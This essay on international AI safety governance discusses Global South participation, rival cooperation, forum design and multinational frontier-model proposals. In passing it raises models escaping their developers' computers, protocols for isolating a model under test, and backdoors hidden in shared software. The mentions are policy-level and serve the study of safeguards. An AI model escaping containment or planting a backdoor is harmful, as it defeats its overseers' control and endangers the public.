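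Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave the example that, in some local languages, the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water". A health chatbot that translates word for word could miss that the woman needs urgent medical help. A nurse who speaks the language would notice the mistake at once, but an engineer in San Francisco would probably never think to test for it.

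Chenai Chair, who directs the Masakhane African Language Hub, suggested that a farming advice tool with a male voice could increase violence against women in places with high gender inequality. This is only a hypothesis. Testing it would take few resources, but a developer would have to hear of it first. Masakhane works on about 50 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages, so even specialists cover only a small part of the problem.

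These examples are about exposure and vulnerability, where local knowledge is most useful. They are much less informative about whether a new model might escape from its developer's computers, which few people outside frontier companies can study. A developer could also learn from a nurse in Malawi without an international summit, by paying local evaluators directly. But companies have so far had little reason to do this on a large scale, and governments that take part in safety talks can press them to.

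Reports of attacks in poorer countries could also help richer ones. Criminals may try a new method on weakly defended banks before using it on better defended ones, so a prompt warning from Accra could protect a bank in Frankfurt.

### Does consent make rules work better?

Saeri and colleagues found that people have to live with AI risks that others are responsible for reducing. These people have a fair claim to some say over those risks. Their governments are also more likely to enforce rules that they helped to write.

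India and China joined the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only after richer countries agreed in 1990 to a fund that would help poorer ones pay for the change. An AI agreement might need a similar incentive, such as early access to strong models for a country's cyber defenders in return for closing its data centres to developers that avoid safety tests.

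Poorer countries have influenced international rules before. Abungu and colleagues discuss the argument that public health matters more than patents. In 2001, World Trade Organization members affirmed that governments could license copies of patented medicines without the patent holder's permission. The claim that moving away from fossil fuels would hold back economic growth, which Abungu and colleagues also discuss, affected climate negotiations.

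They then ask what would happen if these countries decided that highly capable AI was crucial to their development. This is a serious problem for anyone who expects wider participation to produce stricter rules. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) observe in *Network architecture for global AI policy* that many people in lower-income countries already see AI governance as part of a broader effort to use AI for development. Their governments may want more AI sooner, and might vote against a slowdown that Lifland or Häggström would consider essential.

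Broad consent is most useful for rules that take effect where people use AI. An inspector in California doesn't need Kenya's permission to enter an American laboratory, but many governments would have to enforce an import ban on products from uncertified countries, or an agreement to arrest criminals who use AI for attacks.

### What rivals can study together without leaking secrets

Even enemies have shared safety technology when an accident on either side could hurt both. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

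Since 2017, American researchers have written more AI safety papers with Chinese colleagues than with colleagues from any other foreign country. However, most American AI safety papers have no foreign authors.

Cooperation on AI safety could leak dangerous knowledge, and Bucknall and colleagues describe several ways it could go wrong. When safety research also makes models more capable, a trailing rival may gain more from it than the leader. Tests for dangerous biological knowledge can reveal what a government knows about weapons. A partner could also hide a backdoor in software that both sides use.

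The danger of rivals cooperating on AI safety research depends heavily on the subject. Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas of research and find that two, shared protocols and methods of verification, may be particularly suitable.

A protocol might set out how to isolate a model during a test and whom to call if it escapes. Two laboratories can agree on one without showing each other their models. Verification could involve a device that confirms a data centre has stayed within an agreed limit on training, without revealing what the developer trained. Each side would want to check the device for flaws, because it would have to trust the other side's readings, and would have to make sure the device couldn't be used for spying.

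More countries could join the discussion without spreading secrets any further. A hundred governments could learn the result of a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons, while only a few evaluators saw the questions. The governments would have to trust those evaluators, which would be easier if some came from countries without a frontier developer.

### Would more participants slow agreement down?

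Kerry and colleagues expect like-minded allies to achieve the deepest cooperation, because a broader range of countries has less in common. Suppose a rule needs every country's approval, and each country has a 95% chance of accepting it, independently of the others. The chance that all of them accept it would be 90% for two countries, 23% for a body the size of WAICO, with 29 members, and about one in 20,000 for the 193 members of the United Nations.

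A two-thirds majority would almost always approve the same rule, so the voting system matters as much as the number of countries. But if the United States or China votes against a rule, the majority can't force that country to comply.

Small groups aren't always fast. The United States and China took more than two years after their Geneva meeting to agree on an incident channel, and they still haven't said publicly what it is for. Finland and Norway quickly won a much larger group's support for a text, but it doesn't commit anyone to much.

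Kerry and colleagues propose starting with the countries a problem depends on and bringing in others later. Guardrails on military AI, for instance, need an agreement between the United States and China before other countries can achieve much by joining. They prefer many overlapping forums to one global body, partly because others can continue if one fails. They compare this to the internet, which has no central governing body.

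This is a sensible way to avoid waiting for everyone, but it favours countries with large diplomatic services, because a ministry with two AI specialists can't follow seven forums. Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian university IIT Madras raised a related worry in New Delhi. He noted that several AI safety networks were starting at once and asked them to coordinate instead of competing.

### Would other concerns crowd out catastrophic risk?

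The Global South network plans five main projects, on multilingual tests, gender-related harms, public procurement, evaluation methods (with a focus on jobs) and health information. None is about engineered pathogens or models that escape control. Thigo wants the definition of AI safety to include environmental damage, bias and misinformation too. If every meeting has to cover all of this, it may leave little time for the risks that could kill the most people.

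Okolo makes the opposite complaint, that safety discussions have focused too much on speculative existential risks and neglected harms that people already suffer. Both complaints assume that attention is limited, which is true at a two-day summit.

Some of these other concerns could also be catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to assume that governments and companies would take practical precautions. The experts still gave five risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The five included inequality and unemployment, environmental harm, and the concentration of power. But the study counts a loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, so the result doesn't show that unemployment is as serious a risk as human extinction.

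The Finland–Norway call is better evidence that discussions can include many countries and still focus on safety. It is almost entirely about the safety and security of frontier models, and the leaders of Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan signed it. France, a rich country with its own AI industry, hosted the 2025 summit and moved its emphasis away from safety and towards investment. A meeting's agenda may depend more on its host than on how many countries attend.

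### Who answers for a failure?

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), also called the Paris Call, states that no country, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of frontier models alone. This is true, but a company whose model escaped could quote it to argue that others share the blame.

The best protection is to give each participant a separate duty. The Finland–Norway call does this by assigning testing to companies and common standards to governments, but it sets no penalty for a company that ignores its part. Amir Banifatemi, responsible for AI ethics and safety at the technology company Cognizant, told the New Delhi meeting that "there is no penalty of not being safe".

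More participants could make the leading developers more accountable if each had some power over them. A company that can ignore one regulator may find it harder to ignore twenty that share evidence and ask the same questions. Without that power, adding signatories mainly makes the promises look more impressive.

### Should mid-sized countries build a frontier model together?

A group of countries could build its own frontier model instead of asking to join other countries' discussions. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for "bridge powers", meaning mid-sized economies with substantial AI resources. It estimates that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the EU 5%.

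They argue that these countries must otherwise either rely on American or Chinese AI, whose owners can cut them off, or avoid it and fall behind economically and militarily. Seven months after they published this warning, the American government made Anthropic withdraw its best models worldwide. They also predicted that governments would press developers not to publish the weights of the most dangerous models. MiniMax's decision to hold back M4's weights fits that prediction, although nobody has shown that the Chinese government asked for it.

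Countries could afford an advanced AI project if they shared the cost. Abecassis and colleagues cite projections that the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and the largest computing cluster $20.6 billion. Ten countries sharing the cluster equally would pay about $2 billion each. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 either come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure overstates how many the project could recruit, since it includes people who left long ago and may not want to return.

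Computing power is a bigger obstacle. The EU plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 advanced chips each by 2027. If each chip were as fast as Nvidia's B200, 500,000 of them would equal about 1.25 million H100s, only slightly more than SpaceX's Colossus 2 already has at one site. If the largest site's capacity keeps doubling every seven months, it will equal about 3.6 million H100s by the end of 2027. The European chips would also be split across five sites and needed for other work.

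Abecassis and colleagues reply that the partnership wouldn't have to match American spending, because DeepSeek and Mistral achieved comparable results for less. But they describe those companies' models as somewhat below the frontier, and they argue for building a new model because being behind isn't good enough. The examples therefore suggest that lower spending could achieve a less ambitious goal than the one they propose.

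They name CERN, the European physics laboratory, and Airbus as precedents. CERN shares its discoveries with the world, but a partnership with a dangerous model would have to guard the weights from thieves and perhaps from some of its own members. Airbus is a closer comparison because it had to beat a commercial rival, but it was founded in 1970 and didn't deliver more aircraft than Boeing until 2003. Bucknall and colleagues note that ITER, an international fusion project, is nine years behind schedule. An AI model that arrived even one year late would be far from the frontier.

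If the project succeeded, it would spread capability as well as influence. Its members would have a frontier model that they could examine in full and that no foreign government could switch off. It would also add another place where an accident or theft could happen. In Gan's model, a fourth competitor makes a catastrophe somewhat more likely, but a common rule makes a catastrophe far less likely. So a new developer would be most dangerous if it joined the race, and most useful if having a frontier model helped its members persuade the United States and China to accept a common rule.

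A more modest partnership could provide some of the same benefits. Its members could share computers for running the best open-weight models and jointly employ evaluators to test them. This would protect them against a sudden shutdown and give them expertise that other governments would want to draw on, without adding another frontier developer. It wouldn't give them the newest abilities, and they would fall further behind if the strongest developers stopped publishing weights. Neither kind of partnership would change the position of most countries, because few have computers or researchers to contribute.

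### What has participation changed so far?

International meetings have had their clearest effect on companies' safety policies. In Seoul, 16 companies from several countries promised to publish a safety policy before the Paris summit of February 2025. Okolo notes that G42 of the United Arab Emirates published its policy that month. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft did too, and the timing suggests that the deadline prompted the four companies to publish.

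Not all twelve policies that METR counted by the end of 2025 resulted from the Seoul summit, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had theirs before it. China's Z.AI, then called Zhipu, had made the same promise but was not on METR's list. A published policy also doesn't guarantee safe behaviour, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

Wider participation has also improved testing. The safety institutes' joint exercise found failures in Korean and Kiswahili that an English test would have missed. In New Delhi, leading developers promised to share data on how people use their models and to measure performance in more languages. If they keep that promise, outsiders can check whether the gap between languages shrinks.

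The larger political meetings have produced fewer visible results. India set up an AI safety institute in January 2025, which Okolo describes as the first in the Global Majority, and the United States and China have agreed on an incident channel. But no developer is publicly known to have delayed, changed or withdrawn a frontier model because an international forum asked it to.
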